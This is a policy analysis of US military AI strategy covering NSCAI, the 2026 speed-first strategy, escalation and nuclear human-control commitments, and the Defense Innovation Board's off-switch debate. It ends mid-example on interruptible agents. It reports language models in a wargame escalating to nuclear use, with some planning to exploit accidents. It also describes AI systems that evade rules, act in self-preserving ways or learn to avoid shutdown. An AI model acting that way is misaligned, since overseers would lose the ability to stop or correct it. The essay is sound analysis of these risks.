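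In the study, the board wrote that the Pentagon must hurry to "remain ahead" of its adversaries, but it worried most about the gap between the Pentagon and commercial industry. Some readers nevertheless took the study to mean that the United States was losing to its rivals. The Fiscal Times, for example, titled its article *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*.

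### A commission to advance AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in the defense act of August 13, 2018. The American Institute of Physics identified Representative Elise Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind the commission. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, its task was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI and related technologies for national security. Congress had therefore decided before the commissioners first met that AI should advance. The Pentagon later did much the same when it ordered the study of generative AI.

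Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners. In a signing statement printed in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2018), President Trump welcomed the commission but objected to legislators choosing so many members of a body supposedly in the executive branch. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* reported that the commission had a budget of $10 million and 22 months to do its work.

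Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. At the time, he was also a technical adviser to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of the Defense Innovation Board. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The members included Andrew Jassy, head of Amazon Web Services; Safra Catz, head of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, head of research at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud business. Others came from universities, government laboratories and the intelligence agencies' investment fund. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, called the commissioners a diverse group. Their professions varied, but none of them came from an arms control or civil liberties organization. One such organization, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had to sue before the commission opened its records and meetings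 to the public.

NSCAI published its interim report in November 2019. According to its *First Quarter Recommendations*, the commission affirmed in that report that the United States was in "a strategic competition with AI at the center". The first of the report's seven guiding principles was that global leadership in AI is a national security priority. MeriTalk reported that the commission called for work in five areas: research, military and intelligence applications, talent, protection of American advantages, and international cooperation. The commission also warned that federal research spending, as a share of the economy, had fallen to its level before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

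Schmidt told the House science committee on behalf of the NSCAI that because competitors were investing in AI, it was "only reasonable to conclude" that someone could use it to threaten infrastructure, spread disinformation and wage war. This is a fair inference about what could happen, but it does not establish how likely these uses are or how far ahead the competitors are.

### The case for winning

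NSCAI's commissioners approved their final report on March 1, 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some. The *Final Report* warns in its executive summary that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change", and that the American military could lose its technical advantage in the same period.

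The commissioners gave two reasons for hurry. The first was that people could not keep up with cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles that moved at machine speed, so a military without AI would be inviting disaster. The second was that progress in AI builds on itself and gives "significant first-mover advantages". A country that accepted only the first reason would need good AI defenses in time for a war, but one that accepted the second would have to stay ahead permanently, which costs far more.

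| What the commission wanted | Target or sum |
|---|---|
| A military and intelligence agencies ready to use AI | By 2025 |
| Nondefense spending on AI research | Double every year, to $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Expanded federal AI research, described as a "modest down payment" | $40 billion |
| Support for chip factories in the United States | About $35 billion |
| Lead over China in advanced chips | At least two generations |

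Funding that doubled every year to reach $32 billion in 2026 would be about $2 billion in 2022. Schmidt and Work expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Their argument was most concrete on the chip money. A single plant, only 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips, and a shortage of ordinary chips had just cost one American carmaker about $2.5 billion. The commission also wanted coordinated controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

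Much of the chip policy the commission recommended was adopted in 2022, when Congress provided $39 billion to support chip factories and the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and equipment to China. The commission was not solely responsible, because Congress had been working on chip subsidies since 2020. The commission also had a direct link to the White House through commissioner Jason Matheny, who was a technology adviser there from 2021 to 2022.

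Besides speed, the commissioners wanted better testing and senior officials responsible for the proper use of AI. They warned that unchecked autonomous weapons could cause accidental escalation, and they proposed talks with China and Russia, including on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, asked for much more in its annual report on the security effects of the economic relationship with China. Its first recommendation was a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking.

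The commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would also give their supplies a "DX" rating, which requires manufacturers to fill an order before almost all others. The commission did not estimate the program's cost.

The journalist Garrison Lovely found very little evidence in the annual report that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI. More surprisingly, Schmidt and two coauthors argued against an American crash program in March 2025, warning that China would see it as a bid for domination and might respond with sabotage. That December, Congress created the AI steering committee but no program to build AGI.

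The calls for speed depend on three claims: that the rival will build the technology whatever the United States does, that being first brings a lasting advantage, and that caution takes more time than it saves by preventing failures.

### Will the rival build it anyway?

China will almost certainly keep developing military AI as a whole, even if the United States stops. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and its armed forces are buying many kinds of autonomous vehicles.

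The evidence of a race to AGI is more mixed, though the 2024 proposal treated the race as established. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are trying to build AGI, but the Chinese government has put more weight on spreading existing AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI agents and devices. This policy could change quickly, and a secret program might not appear in published plans.

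The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because it suggests that a country organized to race may keep going after learning that no one else is racing. American scientists began the project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued.

Forecasts that China would soon pull ahead have also been too pessimistic so far. FedScoop reported in 2021 that Schmidt and other commissioners thought China might surpass the United States technologically within a few years. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models still come from American companies, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The commission could reply that its warning worked, because the United States restricted chip exports and American companies invested enormous sums. That may be partly true, but that reply makes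 the forecast very hard to check, since a lead by either country would seem to confirm it.

A more basic objection is that the rival's plans depend partly on American ones. If Washington announces that it will try to win a race for AGI, Chinese officials have a new reason to enter it. Defenders of the competitive view answer that neither country can verify the other's restraint, so each must prepare for the worst. This is a good argument for watching China closely and developing ways to verify an agreement, but a weaker one for starting a crash program before anyone knows what China is doing.

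However, better intelligence might not make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its safety level determines the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. So can knowing more about the other teams' abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly what it would gain by cutting corners. The model assumes that a race is under way and that winning it is decisive. Intelligence on a real rival may show that there is no race, as it could have done in 1983.

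### Does being first last?

Schmidt and Work seem to have held two views about the risk of falling behind. They wrote that AI was "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", and expected states, criminals and terrorists to use it. If AI spreads that fast, a lead in the technology won't last long. Even if only the tools spread, and the computing power needed for the biggest breakthroughs stays with a few companies and powerful states, a lead may still be short, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with less advanced chips.

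There is also little historical reason to expect a permanent lead. The United States built the first atomic bomb, and its monopoly lasted four years, though Soviet spies shortened it. Having a technology first also doesn't ensure using it well, since an army can buy the best model available and still have nobody who knows how to fit it into an operation. In that respect, the commission's proposals on training and data were more valuable than its language about supremacy.

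A short lead might matter much more if AI systems could rapidly improve their successors. A country six months ahead might pull further away every week, and its rival might never catch up. This possibility is worth taking seriously because AI already does a growing share of AI research. A control failure would also do the most damage in this scenario, since each system would help design the next one, and the leading country would gain very little from its lead if its systems worked against it.

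For most military uses, being first probably brings a temporary advantage. That advantage is worth pursuing, but it can't justify unlimited risks.

### Does caution cost more than it saves?

Even if Hegseth is right that slowness is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, that does not settle whether to skip a particular test. He was comparing two total risks, whereas a decision about testing depends on how much each risk changes:

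Test if (fall in chance of failure × harm from failure) > (rise in chance of falling behind × harm from falling behind)

Suppose that falling behind a rival has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of harm, while a serious alignment failure has a 10 percent chance and would cause 500. The expected harm from falling behind is 200 units, four times the 50 expected from an alignment failure. Now suppose that a month of testing would raise the chance of falling behind to 20.5 percent and cut the chance of an alignment failure to 8 percent. The testing would be worth doing, because the delay adds 5 units of expected harm (0.005 × 1,000) and the testing removes 10 (0.02 × 500). These numbers are invented, and with different numbers the testing might not be worth doing, but in either case officials have to estimate how much it would change each risk.

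Caution can also speed up adoption by giving people grounds to trust AI systems. GAO reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had designed its Responsible AI program partly for this purpose, and wrote that the department should develop AI responsibly so that troops can "quickly and confidently adopt it". The 2021 commission had also said that justified confidence would speed adoption.

The best argument for fielding AI systems early is that armed forces learn by using them. A test range cannot reproduce everything that troops will try, and a system that stays in the laboratory for five years will be obsolete when it comes out. This argument is persuasive for planning software or a cheap reconnaissance drone, where a failure is quickly visible and does limited harm. It is much less persuasive for weapons, or for an agent with wide access to military networks.

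Competition makes these judgments harder even without an arms race in the strict sense. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as one. He still worried that rival countries would shorten their testing out of fear of each other. Both could then end up with less reliable weapons and no relative advantage. Either could test more without losing ground if it believed the other would too.

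Commercial interests matter most here, because companies that sell AI gain when buyers think delay is dangerous. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says that Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. Those chapters covered the foundations of the Pentagon's use of AI and federal support for AI innovation, including shared cloud computing. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and firms connected to him had made dozens of investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. That December, the Pentagon awarded a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An executive from each company had served on the commission.

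None of this shows that the commissioners were insincere or that they influenced the contract, for which those four companies were the obvious candidates. Without people from industry, the commission would have known much less about AI, and its argument could be right no matter who benefited from it. But a panel with so many members who stood to gain from faster adoption was unlikely to look hard for cases in which the Pentagon should wait. Congress could have appointed a few members specifically to look for them.

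### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth adopted the framing almost completely in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He described military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and referred elsewhere to "the AI arms race". He told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* observed that the Pentagon now treated delay in adopting AI as a strategic risk.

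Hegseth defended none of the three claims behind the framing at length. He named no rival country and gave no evidence about any rival's progress, although there is a classified annex that may do so. He also started from the opposite assessment to the commission's. In 2021 Schmidt and Work had called for speed because the United States was unprepared and China was catching up. Hegseth wanted the military to "build on its lead over our adversaries", and said that no other military could replicate its combat data. A lead should make caution easier, because a country that is ahead can spend a month on testing and still be ahead. Hegseth instead treated the lead as another reason to accelerate, and did not indicate how large a lead would be enough.

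Hegseth's instructions follow from this view of risk. Officials must report every month on how quickly the seven leading projects deploy their systems and complete an operational cycle. The department's AI office will rank a wider group of projects "by speed and impact". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a review of their funding. Hegseth also ordered measures of how much people use each system and what it does for the mission, which might reveal some failures, but he did not ask anyone to count accidents, near misses or cases in which an operator had to overrule a machine.

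The strategy's clearest departure from the commission is on testing, which the commissioners had wanted the Pentagon to expand as AI systems grew in number and complexity. Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" that inhibit rapid fielding, and his list included "test and evaluation and certification" and authorizations to operate, the security approvals that a system needs before it can run on a military network. Some of those approvals are slow and repetitive, and his proposal that one office accept another's approval is a sensible way to save time. But the Defense Science Board had warned in 2016 about the cost of patching systems that the Pentagon had neglected to protect, and the strategy shares the board's urgency without mentioning the experience that prompted it.

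## Escalation and human control of nuclear decisions

Hegseth's claim that speed wins depends on the faster side benefiting from its speed, which is often true in a battle. But in a crisis that neither government wants to turn into a war, both may lose if their machines respond before anyone has worked out what is happening. Together, the two sides' systems can start an unintended fight even if each works as designed.

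### How automated systems could widen a conflict

A harmless case from 2011 shows how this can happen. Two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a biology book called *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, probably because its owner had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied the price by

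0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The real price peaked at about $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed.

Suppose two navies face each other in a disputed strait. A missile can reach a ship in four minutes, and officers need five to identify it, so each navy lets software handle some threats by itself. One side's drones move closer for a better view. The other side's software classes this as preparation for an attack and turns on its targeting radar. The drones' software treats targeting radar as a hostile act and starts jamming it. If each reaction takes 10 seconds, the two systems can make 30 moves in the five minutes that officers need to understand the first move.

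Each government then has to interpret the result, and it sees what the other side did but may not realize how much its own software contributed. A commander who lost a ship while waiting for a human decision has a good reason to delegate more next time, which leaves the other side even less time.

No war is known to have started through AI-driven escalation, so the evidence comes mostly from exercises and expert judgment. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* cites a 2019 RAND Corporation wargame, after which RAND's researchers warned that decisions made at machine speed could escalate a crisis just as quickly. Chu (2026) reports in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* that panelists at a Chinese defense conference in September 2026 said AI had dangerously compressed decision-making.

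Machines can also make escalation less likely. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Restraint would have been much harder if the aircraft had carried a crew. But Trump had hours to decide, and a system programmed to retaliate would have struck without that delay.

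### What the commission said about autonomous weapons

The National Security Commission on AI addressed the risk of escalation in 2021, two years after the Defense Innovation Board used the word "escalatory" in its draft ethical principles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report, lists three possible causes of unintended escalation: systems failing to perform as intended, untested and complex interactions between systems, and people or machines misreading signals. The commission also expected AI to speed up warfare in general, "reducing the time and space available for de-escalatory measures".

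The commission mostly worried about other countries' weapons. It judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures, including Directive 3000.09, could ensure safe and reliable systems. It found little evidence that Russia or China had equally rigorous procedures. It warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and to favor designs that react too quickly for effective human oversight.

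This confidence is hard to reconcile with the commission's own second cause. American testers can examine an American weapon thoroughly, but they cannot test how it would interact with a rival's secret software. Elsewhere in the report, the commission had argued that people could not keep up with attacks at machine speed, so the United States was under the same pressure to delegate as its competitors. Just Security published a different criticism, that the commission should have examined more closely how unpredictable weapons would affect civilians.

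Some of the chapter's remedies did address interactions. It proposed that the United States, Russia and China negotiate an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on a 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in certain situations until a person intervened. In the strait, a tripwire might let the drones jam a radar but not fire on it. This is probably the chapter's most useful technical idea, because it limits the number of moves machines can make, and nobody has to predict each one. But if a navy's drones always pause at a known point, its opponent has a reason to strike when they pause.

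### Why it rejected a treaty ban

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for three main reasons. Governments had discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance without short-notice access to the code in other countries' weapons, which states would refuse. The commission also expected promises from Russia and China to be "empty ones", so a ban would mainly constrain countries that obey international law and might divide the United States from its allies.

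The strongest of these objections is the one about verification. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. The problem of definition is less serious, since the Pentagon had been using its own definition since 2012. The commission did not rule out narrower agreements, and it wanted research on ways to verify them, such as tamper-proof records of a weapon's actions that foreign inspectors could spot-check.

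### The nuclear recommendation

The commission wanted one firm limit, that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to state this publicly, repeat it in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, and press Russia and China for the same promise. It presented the limit as affirming existing policy, under which the president must explicitly authorize any nuclear use.

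The commission admitted that nobody could verify this promise either, but argued that it could still be stabilizing. It called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which countries would have less reason to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. But in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does, so confidence in the other's restraint would not help. The commission was describing what game theorists call an assurance game. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one country in such a game, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

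| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates launch |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 4 | 1 |
| Automate launch | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps people in charge, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half, so an unverifiable promise can help if it raises confidence past that point. If the 4 and the 3 were swapped, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and automation would be better at every value of *p*.

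The payoffs are plausible for most nuclear powers, because an automated launch system could destroy its owner by mistake. NSCAI can therefore reasonably defend treating the two promises differently, since a country that secretly kept autonomous drones might gain a lot and risk much less. But a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders may rank the outcomes differently. The commission cited reports that Russia had installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and acknowledged that a political agreement might not reassure leaders who trust machines more than their own officers.

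### What a promise about the launch order leaves out

Critics reply that AI could cause a nuclear war without giving the launch order. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to delegate a launch to AI, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed are making people more likely to start a war. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Kenneth Payne of King's College London making a similar point, that AI "may shape the perceptions and timelines" that determine whether leaders believe they are in a nuclear war.

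The commission deliberately left this gap in its recommendation. In an accompanying note, it says that AI should assist with early warning, detecting launches, and combining data from several sensors to weed out false detections.

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports incoming missiles. The president has about ten minutes, reads the assessment and orders a launch. The United States has kept its promise that a human would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but whether the decision was good depends almost entirely on the AI system's assessment.

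Even a very accurate warning system could mislead the president, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks made when there is no attack. Suppose also that an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 checks. In 10 million checks, there would be 1,000 attacks and 990 correct alarms, but also about 10,000 false ones. Only about 9 percent of alarms would be real.

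A second sensor with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm about 980 of the real alarms and only about 10 of the false ones, so an alarm from both would be real 99 percent of the time. But if the same AI model interprets both sensors and makes the same mistake with each, the second reading adds no evidence, and the figure stays near 9 percent even though the president would see two confirmations. Missile defense planners faced the same problem when supposedly separate battle groups shared flaws.

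On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers of the North American air defense command and showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. They could do this because they had access to satellite and radar data that did not pass through the faulty computers.

AI might well make false alarms rarer, so banning it from early warning could make things worse. A better rule would require at least one route from the sensors to the president that bypasses the AI, and enough time for people to use it. The promise to keep launch orders under human control is still worth having because it rules out the most dangerous design, but a person with ten minutes and a single source of information has little basis for judgment. In 1985, the Eastport panel insisted on human intervention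 in strategic forces, but it too was thinking mainly of permission to fire.

Planning software raises a related problem. The president would again make the final choice, but software that draws up the options could narrow them first. For example, it could offer three strikes of different sizes and omit the option of waiting for more information.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

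How an AI system judges an opponent matters in both cases, and there is now some experimental evidence on this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

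Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and strategic nuclear strikes were threatened in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

| Highest level reached, as a share of games played | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat of strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
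| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its games against itself, so a single game moves one of these percentages by 7 points.

The last row is also misleading. Payne included random accidents that replaced a model's nuclear-level move with a more severe one. Only the model that had made the move was told. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but accidents twice turned its less severe choices into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical online post, objects that accidents could only escalate. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being raised one to three steps by accident, and this happened 46 times in the 21 games. The post also notes that even for the most aggressive model, tactical nuclear strikes on military targets or anything worse made up no more than 11 percent of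 moves.

The rule is defensible as a test of misread signals, and the results on that point are discouraging. A hotline would help only if the side that made the mistake wanted to admit it, and some models treated their own accidents as an advantage. Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate one, and Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless.

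Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effects. The deadlines set the turn on which a game would end and did not shorten the models' time to think, so the experiment provides little evidence about automated systems reacting to each other within seconds.

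The models' forecasts are more relevant to the president's problem than the number of nuclear strikes. Claude predicted opponents well in games without a deadline, missing by an average of 85 points. But in one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 when it misjudged GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and won. Gemini once wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. An AI adviser that underestimated opponents in this way would give a president false reassurance, which could be as dangerous as a false alarm.

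Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept that such games reveal something about language models but deny that they reveal how people would behave. They suggest that the models escalate because they learned from a literature that covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody can trace the models' choices to particular texts.

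Payne's experiment had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study of a US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. All three of his models are now out of date, and newer ones might do better or worse. He stresses that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are best read as a reason to test any model that would advise on a crisis, and to do so under several kinds of pressure, before relying on its forecasts.

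### From the recommendation to the talks of 2026

In its next posture review, the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon did what the commission had asked and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in July 2022. The commission may have influenced the decision to include the promise, but the wording probably came from elsewhere, because "informing" goes beyond the commission's recommendation.

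That word partly addresses the critics' concern, since a warning of attack informs the president's decision. But an officer who reads out the AI system's conclusion still counts as being in the loop, even with no way to check it.

An American declaration on military AI in February 2023 called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries joined in November had no nuclear clause. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not mention the steps that inform it. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described this as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months of Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had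 wanted such a commitment from China.

In the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act, signed in December 2024, Congress included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by banning federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

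| Commitment | What people must control or take part in | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI's proposal, 2021 | Authorizing nuclear use | No |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Partly |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Defense authorization act, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | No |
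| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Launching major military operations | No |

The commission's proposal for talks with China took longer. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argued in May that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without accepting unrealistic limits on military technology. In September, the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". These measures could help with a misread signal if officials can quickly establish that a machine made a mistake and the other side believes them.

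Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

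Bessent's version covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, so it is broader than the Lima agreement. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Unless the two governments wrote it down, officials on either side will have no text to cite if the other seems to break it. The word "major" also limits what it covers, since no government would call the machines' first moves in the strait (a closer look, a radar and some jamming) a major military operation.

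## The ability to stop a system: from ethical principle to Responsible AI policy

Involving people in the decision to launch an operation does little to help once a machine is doing the wrong thing. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2016 that someone must be able to intervene at that point, but the version the Pentagon adopted came from the Defense Innovation Board (DIB). The DIB called the requirement "governable" and made it the last of its five ethical principles for military AI.

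The study behind the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* began with a protest at Google. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Maven, then an early Pentagon project to identify suspected militants, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, writes that Pentagon leaders needed Silicon Valley's talent and ordered the study to show that they took ethics seriously. Over 15 months, the board consulted more than 100 experts and held a classified session to test its draft against intelligence about AI in warfare. *AI Principles* says that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

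### The argument over an off switch

The Defense Innovation Board met at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019, to vote. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'" and that technical difficulties made them harder. Five of the 12 voting members had dialed in, including the computer designer Danny Hillis, a main participant in the argument.

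Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports that Hillis had built AI systems and found them good at discovering "very tricky ways around the rules" he set. He described some of this behavior as "kind of self-preserving" and thought it might be among the most dangerous things about AI. He wanted a reliable off switch that a person or a machine could trigger. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, thought engineers could build one much as they already protected ordinary computer systems, by having a separate processor make sure the software never did certain things.

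The draft said only that systems must be able to "disengage or deactivate". According to Klare, some members thought this left too much to chance, so the board specified "human or automated" disengagement or deactivation. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the phrase as a compromise on whether to require explicitly that humans be able to turn a system off. The board then approved the five principles unanimously. A system with an automatic cutoff would satisfy the compromise wording even if no person could stop it.

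The Defense Innovation Board explained its caution in a footnote to the supporting document for its *AI Principles*. It noted that the Pentagon already had weapons without AI that nobody could turn off or recall after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". But it also wrote that concerns about AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable". Less than three years earlier, JASON had treated that kind of worry as too remote to deserve much attention.

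The comparison with existing weapons is weaker than the board made it look. A missile that nobody can recall has minutes left to fly and usually one target, so it can make only one mistake, while a system that patrols for a month can repeat the same mistake many times. The board could have set stricter requirements for systems that run for a long time or choose many targets without affecting missiles.

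### What changed in four months

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles on February 24, 2020, after the department's lawyers had edited them. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the final wording.

| | Draft before the vote | Board's recommendation, October 2019 | Pentagon's version, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a system must detect and avoid | Unintended harm and disruption | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
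| What calls for a halt | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | The same | "unintended behavior" |
| Who or what halts it | Not stated | "human or automated" | Not stated |

The board had said that systems "should" have these abilities. The Pentagon made the principle firmer by writing that it "will" design systems to have them.

The change from "harm or disruption" to "consequences" made the principle broader but harder to test, because almost anything can count as a consequence. The board had explained that harm could include damage to the Pentagon's own networks or to its ability to make decisions, which gives testers examples to start from.

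Deleting "escalatory" did not narrow the principle's formal scope, because "unintended behavior" still covers escalation, but it removed the only hazard the board had named. A tester who read the board's version would have had to ask what escalation by a particular system would look like, a question that is easy to miss when every system is working as designed.

Removing "human or automated" made the text nearly the same as the draft that board members had found inadequate. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the principle meant that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. His reading is natural, but it doesn't specify who must have that ability. Still, the change mattered less in practice than it appears to, because the "or" in the board's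 wording had already allowed designers to leave people out.

Shanahan told reporters that the edits kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations, and pointed out that one edit went further than the board had. The board wanted technical experts to understand how an AI system works, and the Pentagon extended this to all "relevant personnel", which should include the operator who has to decide whether to stop the system. But the Pentagon dropped the word "outcomes" from the board's recommendation that people remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems.

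### What an engineer would have to build

People can stop a misbehaving system only if someone or something notices the problem, the order to halt reaches the system, and the system does not prevent it from taking effect.

The Defense Innovation Board wanted designers to list the ways a system might fail, such as through enemy manipulation, influences missing from the designers' model, or the system's ability to modify itself. It also wanted systems to detect when they were operating outside the conditions they were built for, then ask a person for guidance or stop. The Board considered this less important for low-risk uses of mature technology. Like the monitors proposed in 2016, such a self-check would miss a badly specified task.

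Delivering a halt order is partly a security problem. If the system obeys any halt order, an enemy can stop it, so it must verify who sent the order. The component that carries out the order must also keep working when the rest of the system has failed, which is a good reason to use separate hardware, as Medin suggested.

The engineer also has to decide what "halt" means. Disengaging a weapon stops the attack but leaves the machine running, while deactivating it turns the machine off, which will crash an aircraft in flight.

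The last requirement is the least familiar, because ordinary machines do not learn from being switched off. The board cited research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on how a learning system might. They imagined a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Suppose it earns 60 points for sorting and 100 for fetching, but it rains half the time, and whenever it rains the operator switches the robot off and carries it in, so it earns nothing:

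Fetch boxes: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 points on average

Sort boxes: 60 points

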